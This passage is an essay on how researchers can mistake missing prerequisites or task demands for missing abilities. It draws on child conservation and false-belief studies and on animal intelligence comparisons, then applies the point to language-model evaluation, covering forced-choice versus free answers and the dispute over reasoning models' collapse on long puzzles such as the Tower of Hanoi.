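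The children who passed from the start often explained that a change in one dimension made up for a change in another, or that the change was reversible. The newly successful children more often pointed out that nobody had added or taken anything away, so they had not simply memorised what they heard. Gelman counts this among the studies that revealed an existing capacity, but fast learning could also mean that the idea is easy to learn once somebody mentions it.

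Kingsley and Hall took nearly the opposite approach in 1967. They thought earlier attempts to teach conservation had failed because children lacked much of the background knowledge the task requires. They used Gagné's hierarchies to divide conservation of weight and length into simpler skills, which they taught to five- and six-year-olds over several sessions. The trained children improved, and the training transferred somewhat to conservation of amounts of clay.

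This is good evidence that children of this age can learn to pass, but like Wiegand's study, it does not show which lessons they needed. A Gagné sequence also leads step by step to the final task, so its last lessons are hard to distinguish from teaching conservation itself. Stopping some children's training just before those lessons would show how much children gain from the earlier skills alone.

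Researchers sometimes ask whether children who learned conservation in an experiment understand it as well as those who learned it in ordinary life. Zroback, in *Inducing Liquid Conservation in Children Using a Modified Halford Learning Theory Model*, compared 20 children who already passed a liquid conservation test, 20 who failed and then had direct lessons, and 20 who failed and had no lessons. After one day and after six, the taught children did much better than the untaught ones but not as well as those who had already passed. Zroback took this to mean that how children acquire conservation affects how well they perform.

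But he had chosen the first group because they passed, while the taught group included any children for whom the lessons had not worked, so the scores would differ even if every child who learned had learned perfectly. Comparing only the successful children in each group is fairer. Zroback gave these children six more trials meant to make them abandon conservation, and both the taught and the untaught children strongly resisted.

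A learner's reasons can be better evidence of understanding than their answers, but a lesson can also teach the learner what reasons to give. Zroback describes a study in which Rattan taught some children rules in words while others only watched or handled the materials. The rules made a difference only when Rattan took the children's explanations into account. The children who had heard the rules may have understood conservation more deeply, as Rattan believed, or they may have been better at explaining what both groups knew.

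### Does a weak prerequisite hide a skill or block its learning?

The same problem is harder to settle in the dispute over false beliefs. Inhibitory control and switching between rules are both parts of *executive function*, a set of abilities people use to control what they do. Preschoolers with better executive function also tend to do better on false-belief tasks. Im-Bolter et al. (2016) cite a meta-analysis in which executive function and false-belief performance shared 15% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.39), or 8% (about 0.28) after allowing for verbal ability.

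The link could arise because weak executive function hides what children know about beliefs, as Setoh and colleagues argued, or because it blocks learning. To learn from Sally's mistake, a child has to stop thinking about where the marble really is, notice that the prediction was wrong and change it.

Benson, Sabbagh and colleagues (2013), in *Individual differences in executive functioning predict preschoolers' improvement from theory-of-mind training*, tested whether executive function predicts how much children learn. They chose 24 three-and-a-half-year-olds who had done poorly on false-belief tasks. They showed the children stories about people looking for something that had been moved, and explained what happened, in two sessions over two weeks. Children with better executive function improved more and sooner, and better explained why the person looked in the wrong place. These results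 held after controlling for age, language, earlier understanding of minds and any improvement in executive function during the study.

All the children had lessons, and the researchers measured their executive function without training it. The result is therefore consistent with weak executive function blocking learning, but some other difference between the children could have contributed to it. The final test also could not distinguish children who hadn't learned from children who had learned but couldn't show it. Benson (2014) acknowledges in her doctoral thesis, *The Interactive Effects of Executive Functioning and Relevant Experience*, that all the children may have learned about false beliefs, while only those with strong executive function could show it on the test.

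Executive function can affect how people show what they know. Benson describes WBA, a man whose executive function was impaired by a stroke. On standard false-belief tasks, he answered like a young three-year-old. He did very well when he did not know where the object was and so had no knowledge of his own to set aside. He had presumably learned as a child that people can be mistaken, so the stroke could not have stopped him from learning it.

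There are also signs that hiding is not the whole explanation for children. In one kind of task, the child sees someone search for an object in the wrong place and has to explain why. The child no longer has to resist pointing to the object, but success is still related to executive function. Some psychologists reply that children must still set aside their own knowledge to give a good explanation, in which case the task removes only one of the demands on executive function.

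A comparison between countries is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the hiding account. Chinese children aged three and a half had executive function similar to that of American four-year-olds, yet did no better on false-belief tasks than Americans their own age. If children lacked only executive function, the Chinese children should have done better. Benson suggests that they may have had less of the experience that teaches children about beliefs. For instance, many had no siblings, and preschoolers with siblings tend to do better on false-belief tasks.

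Her own study followed children for six months instead of teaching them. She tested 81 children who were about three and a half, and invited back those who had scored 50% or less on false-belief tasks. The final sample at the second test was 41 children. To estimate their experience, she counted the child-aged siblings at home and recorded how parents talked about thoughts and knowledge when telling a story from a wordless picture book.

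If executive function helps children learn from experience, children with plenty of both should improve most, and Benson found that they did. Early executive function and experience together predicted later false-belief scores, even after she controlled for executive function at the second test. Later executive function and experience did not together predict the earlier scores. Executive function and experience also interacted when she measured everything at the same time, but this effect was smaller. Benson concluded that executive function helps children both to learn about beliefs and to reason about them in the moment.

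Timing is central to her argument. She points out that an interaction alone could arise, as in the multiplicative model, if experience taught children about beliefs while executive function separately helped them answer. In that case, executive function on the day of the final test should matter, not executive function six months before. But tests of executive function in preschoolers are imprecise, so an earlier score can carry extra information about a child's present ability even after controlling for the later one. Children whose parents often talk about thoughts may also differ in other ways. The study makes it more likely that executive function helps children learn, but it does not rule out the alternative.

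In *Developing Conflict Monitoring Abilities Predict Children's Revision of an Intuitive Theory*, Holstein, Theobald and colleagues (2025) found that children's growing ability to notice conflict predicted whether they changed an intuitive theory, as Benson's account suggests it would. But a predictive relationship is again weaker evidence than a training experiment.

*The reciprocal relationship between executive function and theory of mind* describes another experiment, which trained the skills themselves. Three- and four-year-olds had lessons about once a week. Some practised sorting cards by one rule and then by another, and others practised false-belief tasks. Each kind of training also improved scores on the other task. If executive function were a prerequisite for understanding false beliefs, we would expect card-sorting practice to improve false-belief scores. The improvement in the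 other direction suggests that the two tasks have something else in common, such as seeing that one thing can have two descriptions. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, still consider it an open question how far understanding other minds depends on abilities such as executive function.

Changing the order of training would be a more direct test. One group of children would practise holding back responses and then have Benson's false-belief lessons, and another group would do the two in reverse order. If weak executive function only hides what children have learned, both groups should do well by the end. If it blocks learning, the children who had the lessons first should gain much less. The researchers would have to check that the practice had improved children's ability to hold back responses, since the gain Blakey and Carroll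 report was in working memory. They would also have to test both groups soon after training, before the children with improved executive function had time to learn about beliefs at home.

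## How the method can assume the ability it tests for

Researchers can test one ability only by assuming that the learner has others, and sometimes they assume the very ability they are testing. In *Sobre a prática da teoria de Piaget*, the Portuguese translation of a 1977 article, Smedslund describes running into this problem during about eight years of research in Piaget's tradition. A researcher has to assume that a child understood the question in order to decide whether the child reasons logically, but has to assume that the child reasons logically in order to decide whether the child understood the question.

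The second half of this circle, which he had also discussed in a 1970 paper, is less obvious. Suppose a researcher wants to check that a child understands the sentence "stick A is longer than stick B". The child should agree that B is shorter than A and deny that B is longer than A. If the child agrees that each stick is longer than the other, the child may not know what "longer" means, or may know but not mind the contradiction.

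*Piaget on the child's understanding of the necessity of logical laws* (Kelly, 1980) discusses Piaget's interview with a seven-year-old called Tu about why boats float. Tu said that wooden boats float because they are light and big boats because they are heavy, but also that heavy things do not stay on top of water. The philosopher Johnson took this as evidence that young children see no need to avoid contradicting themselves. He rejected the objection that Tu had misunderstood the questions. He argued that this objection would make consistency the test of understanding, so a child who gave inconsistent answers could never count as having understood.

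Kelly replies that Tu may have been thinking of large toy boats, which are heavy compared with small ones, or may have used "heavy" in two senses. He also asks how Piaget and Johnson would recognise understanding if consistency has nothing to do with it. He accepts that understanding cannot require perfect consistency, because then nobody would understand anything.

Smedslund's remedy was to always assume that people are logical, given what they believe, and to study how they understand the situation. Always assuming that they understand the situation would be absurd. Researchers who sometimes assume logic and sometimes assume understanding have no rule for choosing between the two, and each check requires another, with no rule for when to stop.

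This policy often works well. A child who follows Rule I on the balance scale is reasoning correctly from the false belief that only weight matters. Smedslund recalls a boy who failed nearly all the tasks but was remarkably good at measuring length. The boy's father was a carpenter who often let him watch and help. Explaining the boy's results by his experience is more useful here than judging his logic.

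Under this policy, no failure can count as evidence against a learner's logic. In the multiplicative model, the policy amounts to fixing the target skill, *a*, at 1. A child who succeeds 45% of the time then has *p* = 0.45, and one who never succeeds has *p* = 0. Every possible score fits, so the scores can't show whether *a* is 1. The policy also gives an odd explanation of how people notice their own mistakes. An adult who says "no, wait, that doesn't follow" seems to have found an error in reasoning, but Smedslund would have to call it a change in how the person understood the problem. Looking for misunderstandings first is sensible, but a rule that every failure is a misunderstanding assumes the ability the experiment is meant to test.

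Researchers can often avoid this circularity without such a rule, because a child may need much simpler reasoning to show that they understand a question than to answer it. A child who can point to the longer of two sticks, however they are arranged, probably knows what "longer" means. Pointing requires comparing two sticks, whereas transitive inference requires combining two comparisons, so the researcher can assume the first skill while testing the second. Similarly, Piaget could have made sure that Tu was thinking of the same boat throughout by putting one in front of Tu and asking whether it was heavy, whether it would float and whether heavy things float.

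Circularity is harder to avoid when the target skill is part of knowing what a word means. A child who says that a spread-out row has "more" checkers may be using "more" to mean "longer". The obvious check, spreading out a row and asking whether there are now more checkers, is the conservation test itself.

### Four ways to assume the answer

Smedslund's circle concerns logic and understanding, but a study of any skill can use a method that assumes the answer. Suppose a tester wants to know whether pupils can carry when they add 27 and 48.

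The help may do part of the target task. The tester writes a small 1 above the tens column to make the sum easier to remember. Pupils who write only the last digit of each column's total will now get 75, even if they don't know where the 1 came from.

Training meant to supply a missing prerequisite may also teach the target skill. Suppose a tester wants to know whether pupils can carry in addition, suspects that they do not understand the headings "tens" and "units", and explains the headings with a dozen worked sums that involve carrying. The pupils have then seen carrying demonstrated a dozen times, so passing the test afterwards would not show that they could already do it. Gelman's 1969 training on number and length raised the same worry.

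Sometimes the only evidence that a prerequisite was missing is that supplying it led to success. For example, if more pupils get a sum right with a friendlier tester, a researcher may conclude that they had lacked confidence. Unless the researcher measured their confidence separately, that conclusion only restates that they did better with the friendlier tester. Smedslund makes a similar complaint about Piaget, who found that children often pass one task and fail another with the same logical structure. Piaget attributed this to the *resistance* of the second situation, but he had few ways to measure resistance apart from the failure it was meant to explain.

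Finally, researchers may blame every failure on yet another missing prerequisite. If the pupils still cannot carry when adding, perhaps they were tired, or the numbers were too close together on the page. Each suggestion may be reasonable, but if researchers can always offer another, no result could show that the pupils lack the skill. Psychologists who compare the intelligence of different animals have argued about this problem for decades.

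### Hungry rats and disappointed goldfish

*The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) traces the dispute to Edward Thorndike, who gave similar tasks to fishes, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys. Monkeys seemed to learn more than cats, and faster, but Thorndike saw the same kind of learning in all of them and suggested that it worked the same way in every animal. Many psychologists accepted this and studied only a few convenient species. Bitterman thought the idea needed a proper test.

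An animal may fail a test because it is not hungry enough, cannot tell two lights apart or finds a lever awkward to press. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, calls such influences *contextual variables*. Researchers cannot remove them by treating two species alike, since it makes no sense to say that a goldfish and a rat are equally hungry.

Bitterman's solution was *systematic variation*. To find out whether hunger explains a failure, the researcher repeats the experiment with animals that have gone without food for different lengths of time. If one species fails at every level of hunger and another succeeds over a wide range, hunger is probably not the reason. The researcher then varies the other contextual variables in the same way, until a difference in intelligence is the only plausible explanation left. Abramson (2023), in *Research Methods in Comparative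 Psychology*, still teaches this as a way to choose between explanations.

The method takes a lot of work. With five contextual variables at four levels each, changing one at a time takes 16 versions of the experiment, and trying every combination takes 1,024. Macphail notes that this is why researchers have rarely used it. They have tended to assume that reasonable changes in the conditions would make no difference.

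In one of his own comparisons, Bitterman examined how rats and goldfish respond when a reward shrinks. In 1942, Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for 256 food pellets and then gave them only 16. They soon ran more slowly than rats that had received 16 all along. In 1967, Lowes and Bitterman trained goldfish to swim for 40 worms and then gave them four. The goldfish did not slow down. Bitterman proposed that rats learn to expect a particular reward, whereas fish only learn to respond to a stimulus and cannot associate one stimulus with another.

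Bitterman later disproved this himself. He rewarded goldfish for nosing a target that showed, for example, a horizontal line on red or a vertical line on green. The fish then learned to choose between the two lines alone, and finally between the two colours alone. They learned the colours faster if the correct colour had earlier appeared with the correct line. They must have associated the line with the colour, which was the kind of learning Bitterman had thought fish lacked.

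This did not explain why the goldfish kept swimming at full speed, but Macphail argued that rats do not always slow down either. They do not slow down in a runway when the reward changes from a strong sugar solution to a weak one, although they show the effect when researchers measure their drinking instead. Rats about 24 days old slow down clearly when running for milk but only marginally when running for pellets. Researchers may therefore have used the wrong reward for goldfish or measured the wrong behaviour.

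After reviewing many such comparisons, Macphail concluded that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intelligence between any two non-human vertebrate species. A contextual variable could have caused each reported failure. He therefore proposed that psychologists accept the *null hypothesis*, the default assumption that there is no difference, until somebody disproves it. He admitted that there was far too little evidence to adopt it with confidence.

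### Replies to Macphail

In one of about thirty commentaries printed with the article, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow pointed out that failing to demonstrate a difference is not the same as showing that there is none. A small or badly designed experiment will usually find no difference between species even if one exists, so Macphail's conclusion can be no stronger than the experiments behind it.

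James Kalat imagined visitors from another planet comparing an abacus, a slide rule and several computers. When the abacus fails at trigonometry, one visitor suggests that it might succeed under the right conditions. Kalat's point was that researchers can assume by default either that all species are equally intelligent or that a frog cannot do a complex task until it has done one. Macphail replied that when researchers test two species together, the natural starting assumptions are that neither can learn the task and that they do not differ. But this leaves open what to conclude when one species learns and the other fails, which is the case Kalat had in mind.

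Edmund Fantino could not think of any data that would refute Macphail's null hypothesis. He also gave an example of how researchers' expectations affect their search for excuses when a subject fails. Early results suggested that pigeons could learn to produce random sequences and people could not. Nobody concluded that pigeons were better at solving problems, and researchers went on to show that people could also learn to produce random sequences with suitable training. Fantino argued that if humans deserve such patience, the null hypothesis should cover them too.

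Macphail answered that he had not simply appealed to unknown factors, since later experiments had usually made the reported differences disappear. He made an exception for humans, because no change in conditions would teach a dolphin differential calculus. This reply is sensible, and it means he did regard some failures as conclusive. However, he gave no rule for how large or persistent a failure must be, so it is unclear why the dolphin's failure should count when the goldfish's does not.

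The goldfish had failed many times. Bitterman listed experiments that used pellets, live worms and liquid food as rewards, and that measured swimming, striking a target and feeding. Monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial slowed down as rats do, whereas toads and turtles gave results like those of goldfish. This pattern fits the animals' evolutionary relationships. If unsuitable rewards had caused the failures, it would be a coincidence that they were unsuitable for just these animals.

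In response, Macphail proposed more specifically that goldfish may not easily distinguish the lingering effects of a large reward from those of a small one. He conceded that the variety of rewards already tried made this less plausible. But he also found a weakness in Bitterman's latest explanation, that goldfish do not recall the previous reward at the start of the next trial. The goldfish had failed to slow down even when trials were only 15 seconds apart, a gap short enough that, on Bitterman's own assumptions, the effects of the last reward should still have been present. Both men were now proposing causes that an experiment could rule out, which is much better than saying that something may have been wrong with the conditions.

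Timothy Johnston objected to how much help Macphail was willing to overlook. In a *radial maze*, an animal collects food from the ends of several arms and does well if it remembers which arms it has already visited. Pigeons at first did much worse than rats, but Roberts and Van Veldhuizen got them to do as well through what Macphail called relatively minor changes. Johnston pointed out that these changes included up to 200 training trials and coloured cards inside the maze, neither of which rats need. He thought this showed that rats have better spatial memory, at least in degree.

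But the pigeons may have needed the extra training because the maze suited them badly. Johnston cited an experiment by Spetch and Edwards in which pigeons flew between perches and, without special training, did as well as rats. He took this as evidence that memory is adapted to each animal's way of life. Macphail asked whether Johnston would have given up this view if the pigeons had failed, or would have said that the perches were not natural enough. A researcher can explain away a failure on ecological grounds just as easily as by appealing to contextual variables.

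More recent reviews still disagree. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accept that there are no differences in kind but argue that species differ in how carefully researchers must allow for contextual variables. On this view, the amount of help an animal needs is a measure of its intelligence. But as the pigeon example shows, that amount also depends partly on the equipment. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* draws on research with birds to argue that intelligence does vary between species, and that animals can do more than form associations.

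### Crediting learners with too much

Macphail was mainly concerned with researchers who underestimate animals. Gelman likewise argued that psychologists had underestimated preschool children. Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado defended Piaget against this charge in their 1996 paper *In Defense of Piaget's Theory*. They argued that his critics had worried about overlooking abilities that children have, and too little about crediting them with abilities they lack. When researchers simplify a task, they may remove the part that required the ability, and then credit children with an ability that the new task no longer tests.

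On this view, children who can read an answer off a row of sticks, or treat a pile of blocks as a single object, have passed a test of something else, not an easier test of transitive inference or classification. Lourenço and Machado also stressed that Piaget wanted to know whether children grasp that a conclusion *must* be true. Choosing the longer stick, as the children in Bryant and Trabasso's study did, does not show that they grasp this.

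An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Of 100 children, 40 have the target skill. A strict test requires them to explain their answers, so half of those with the skill fail, while only 5% of the others pass. On an easy test with a shortcut, 95% of the children with the skill pass, but so do 40% of those without it.

| Test | Children who pass | Passed and have the skill | Failed but have the skill |
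|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 23 | 20 of 23 (87%) | 20 of 77 (26%) |
| Easy | 62 | 38 of 62 (61%) | 2 of 38 (5%) |

The strict test underestimates how many children have the skill, and the easy test overestimates it. Passing the strict test is good evidence that a child has the skill, and failing the easy test is good evidence that a child lacks it. Failing the strict test or passing the easy one is much weaker evidence.

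Lourenço and Machado's argument is strongest when someone can identify the shortcut and show that children use it, as Chapman and Lindenberger did for objects laid out in order of size. Without such evidence, the argument can become as hard to refute as Macphail's null hypothesis, because a critic could say that any task young children pass must test something simpler. Asking children for reasons does not solve the problem, because a child may know that a conclusion must be true but be unable to say why. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. If transitive inference includes knowing that the answer could not be otherwise, a correct choice is not enough to show it, and researchers should say so before they see the results.

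### Safeguards

The best way to avoid inventing a prerequisite is to measure it separately, ideally with a test that does not depend on the disputed ability. Macphail's explanation of the goldfish results suggests a way to do this. When researchers alternate large and small numbers of pellets, rats learn to run faster on the trials with the larger reward. They do not learn this with strong and weak sugar solutions, which also fail to produce disappointment in a runway. Researchers could therefore alternate large and small rewards for goldfish. If the fish learned the pattern but still did not slow down after a lasting cut in the reward, that would be evidence against Macphail's explanation. If they did not learn it, the result would be less clear, because an animal also has to remember the last reward to follow the pattern.

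Another check is to use the same materials for an easier task. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas recommends a series of increasingly difficult tasks that use the same kinds of stimuli, responses and rewards. An animal that passes one level and fails the next can evidently see the stimuli and wants the food. Macphail replied that a contextual variable can affect one task and not another. In one experiment, pigeons that chose between lit food trays at first made slightly more errors than pigeons that chose between lit keys. But when the researchers repeatedly switched which colour earned the food, the tray group made far fewer errors than the key group. Success on the easier task therefore makes a problem with the materials less likely but doesn't rule it out.

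To prevent an endless search for excuses, researchers can decide in advance which prerequisites they will consider, which kinds of help they will try, and which results will count as failure. They might try five kinds of help with 20 learners each, for instance, and conclude that the learners lack the skill if none of them succeeds. This supplies the stopping rule that Smedslund found missing, but any such rule is partly arbitrary. The list may omit the prerequisite that mattered. Small groups can also miss a rare ability. If 14% of learners could succeed with a certain kind of help, a group of 20 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty. Researchers should therefore conclude only that learners like these failed with this help, and a later researcher may reopen the question with a new suggestion and evidence for it.

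A stopping rule is of little use if failures go unreported. Thomas complained that Macphail wanted repeated failures as evidence, although journals seldom publish them. A journal had rejected one of Thomas's own studies, and both the editor and a reviewer had mentioned its negative results.

That study also shows the value of transfer tests. Thomas gave rats 300 five-trial problems in which they had to choose the odd one out of a set of stimuli. The rats soon did better than chance on the second trial but never on the first. They could evidently see or smell the differences, and they quickly learned which stimulus earned food in each problem, but they did not apply the idea of oddity to a new set. A researcher who averaged all five trials might have concluded that they did. Macphail suggested that learning about the particular stimuli had distracted the rats from the general rule, and proposed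 giving them only one trial per problem. Failure on new material may mean that the learner lacks the idea, or only that the training drew attention to something else. Success is also ambiguous if the new material allows the same shortcut as the old.

Researchers can also compare the amount of training learners needed with the amount it would take to teach the skill from nothing. If five-year-olds pass a conservation test after ten trials but need sixty to learn an equally complicated made-up rule, they probably knew something about conservation beforehand. The comparison depends on the two rules being equally hard to learn, which is difficult to establish, especially since a made-up rule may be harder to remember. The same difficulty arises when researchers measure how much a language model learned in fine-tuning.

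Finally, researchers can predict which mistakes a missing prerequisite should cause. In Siegler's copying test, five-year-olds mainly got the distances wrong, whereas general trouble with memory or attention would more likely have caused errors in the number of weights too. In *What Should Comparative Psychology Compare?*, Innis and Staddon (1989) similarly advise researchers who study animals to compare the mechanisms behind behaviour, not just how well each species performs. A proposed mechanism has to account for particular errors as well as the total score. Two mechanisms can still predict the same errors. For example, a child may follow Rule I because they don't notice distance, or because they notice it but think it irrelevant.

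## Reducing task demands when testing language models

The simplest way to apply compensation to a language model is to change how it has to answer. Hu and Frank did this with 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected a demanding format to hold back small models more than large ones, just as it holds back younger children more than older ones, and tested this with the group-by-task design.

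### The demand gap

In one comparison, researchers tested models in two ways. One problem asked how much a coat costs if a chair and the coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. In the free version, the model wrote its own answer and the researchers read it. In the *forced choice* version, the model wrote nothing, and the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one.

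The other comparison was between asking a model for a judgement and inferring the judgement from the model's probabilities. To test grammar, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They either asked the model which sentence was more grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. A model that has learned the grammar may still fail when asked directly if it cannot follow the question.

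| Domain | More demanding version | Less demanding version | Did the gap shrink significantly with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in grids of digits | Write the missing digits | Choose from listed answers | Yes |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Choose between the right and the tempting answer | No |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the probability of the right word | Yes |
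| Grammar | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes |

The *demand gap* is the difference between a model's results on the two versions. Models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. In the Pythia family, however, the gap hardly changed with size in three of the four domains. Hu and Frank suggest that this may be because the Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

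The researchers also tested ten copies of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. On digit patterns and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier in training with the less demanding version of the test. A tester who used only the more demanding version would have concluded that the model acquired the ability later than it did.

A forced choice removes some unrelated demands, but it can also make the right answer easier to guess. A model that knows nothing will get about half of the two-option questions right, but almost none if it has to write the answer. Suppose a small model scores 50% on the forced choice and 2% on free answers, while a large model scores 90% and 80%. The gap is 48 points for the small model and only 10 for the large one, but the small model's 50% could be pure guesswork. A large gap is therefore evidence of a hidden ability only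 if the forced-choice score is clearly better than chance.

Even a score above chance can mislead, as the problems that have a tempting wrong answer show. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, while larger models gave the tempting one a much higher probability. But the small models gave both answers low probabilities, and gave much higher ones to other, stranger answers. They probably had not recognized that the tempting answer was wrong, and may have lacked the skills needed to reach it.

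The grammar results avoid the guessing problem because both versions offer a choice of two sentences, so a guesser would score 50% on either version. Word prediction avoids it too, because the researchers compared probabilities instead of counting right answers. These two domains are better evidence that a demanding question can hide what a small model has learned, although the grammar result was only just statistically significant.

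The wrong answers offered as options also matter. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better when they wrote answers than when they chose from options. Some wrong options were designed to be hard to reject, which may have made choosing the harder task.

### Demands that people do not notice

A child in an experiment may be shy, bored or unable to put an answer into words. A model has none of these problems, but it may have trouble with things that a child finds easy. Hu and Frank had no direct way to identify such demands, so they assumed that a test was less demanding if it resembled the model's training or narrowed the possible answers.

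Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers readily doubt a model's successes but tend to take its failures at face value. One of their examples is a dispute over analogies between strings of letters, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ." Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on such problems. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell, and the two researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did poorly unless they could run a program. People have to count too, but they can easily look back at the alphabet in front of them.

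People may also get help that models do not. Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, whereas the models saw only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences that were more deeply nested than those the people had seen. The examples may have taught the models something as well as explaining the task, but the people's practice may have done the same for them.

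Another demand is having to answer at once. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can instead repeat its internal computation before producing a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Its parameters did not change, so it had not learned anything in between.

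Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This makes sense of the glow-stick example, but it leaves open which conditions count as ideal. If they include a program that counts letters, it is unclear why they should exclude one that solves the analogy. Without a limit, testers could explain away any failure, as Macphail's critics complained about goldfish. Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to find out whether the failure comes from the mechanism that normally produces its successes or from something that interferes with it. That would be good evidence, but researchers seldom know the mechanism.

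They also accept that a model can succeed without the ability being tested. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would pass many arithmetic tests but could not add numbers outside the table. However, they see no reason to deny that a model can add merely because its method differs from a person's, as long as the method works on new problems.

### The dispute over long puzzles

These questions received wide press coverage in 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer, failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. The Apple researchers chose puzzles partly because models may already have seen the questions in standard mathematics tests. One sign of this was that models scored lower on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people had done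 better in 2025.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but collapsed at about seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

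Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the collapse on the design of the test. His clearest point was that Shojaee and colleagues had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. If the boat holds three, there is no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which requires only 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles had not caused the collapse.

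Lawsen also argued that long answers exceed the limit on a model's output. But he estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for up to 12 disks, and he concedes that most models failed well before that. He suggests that they stopped early to avoid a long answer, and cites a model that wrote that it was doing so. A model that merely stops early should still get the moves right up to that point, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves for ten.

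*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks, so answer length cannot fully explain the failures.

The same model did much better on solvable versions of the river puzzle, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes many moves but little planning, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time by repeating the same two trips. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such simple pattern works. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

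### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse can happen even if a model is equally good at every move. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *n* moves without an error with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
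| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its first error comes after about 100 moves on average, regardless of the number of disks. This error rate would roughly account for the early errors that are evidence against an output limit. It does not explain why the models sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

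Shojaee and colleagues found that one model still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, so random choices between tokens were not the main cause. But errors can also arise in the computation that produces the probabilities. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up as a model processes many similar tokens, until one is large enough to change the output. In the simplest version of their formula, with two ways for the output to go wrong, accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, and a noise rate, *r*:

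accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(rc²)</sup>

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The general formula closely matched the accuracy of three models on most of eight repetitive tasks, but it failed completely in one case. Raju and Netrapalli therefore see no need to assume that reasoning collapses.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used compensation to separate carrying out a plan from making one. Models were given a list of common words, each with a number. They were then given one word at a time and had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But the models in this experiment answered without written working, and even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps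 without a mistake. They were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, like the children who could exchange blocks as a separate exercise but made mistakes during the full task.

The researchers also replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the worse a model did on the next step. When all were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect after 100 steps. Earlier mistakes still made ordinary models less accurate when they were prompted to write out their working, but did not affect reasoning models that had learned to write it out through reinforcement learning.

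A more extreme form of help solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not a reasoning model. For each of the 1,048,575 moves, a program gave the model a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. It repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by *k* votes with probability:

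1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>k</sup>)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves if mistakes are independent. They were not quite independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system still made no errors.

This result shows that a small model can reliably apply a given strategy one move at a time. It provides little evidence about whether the model could have found the strategy or kept its place in a long solution, because the program supplied the strategy and removed the need to keep track.

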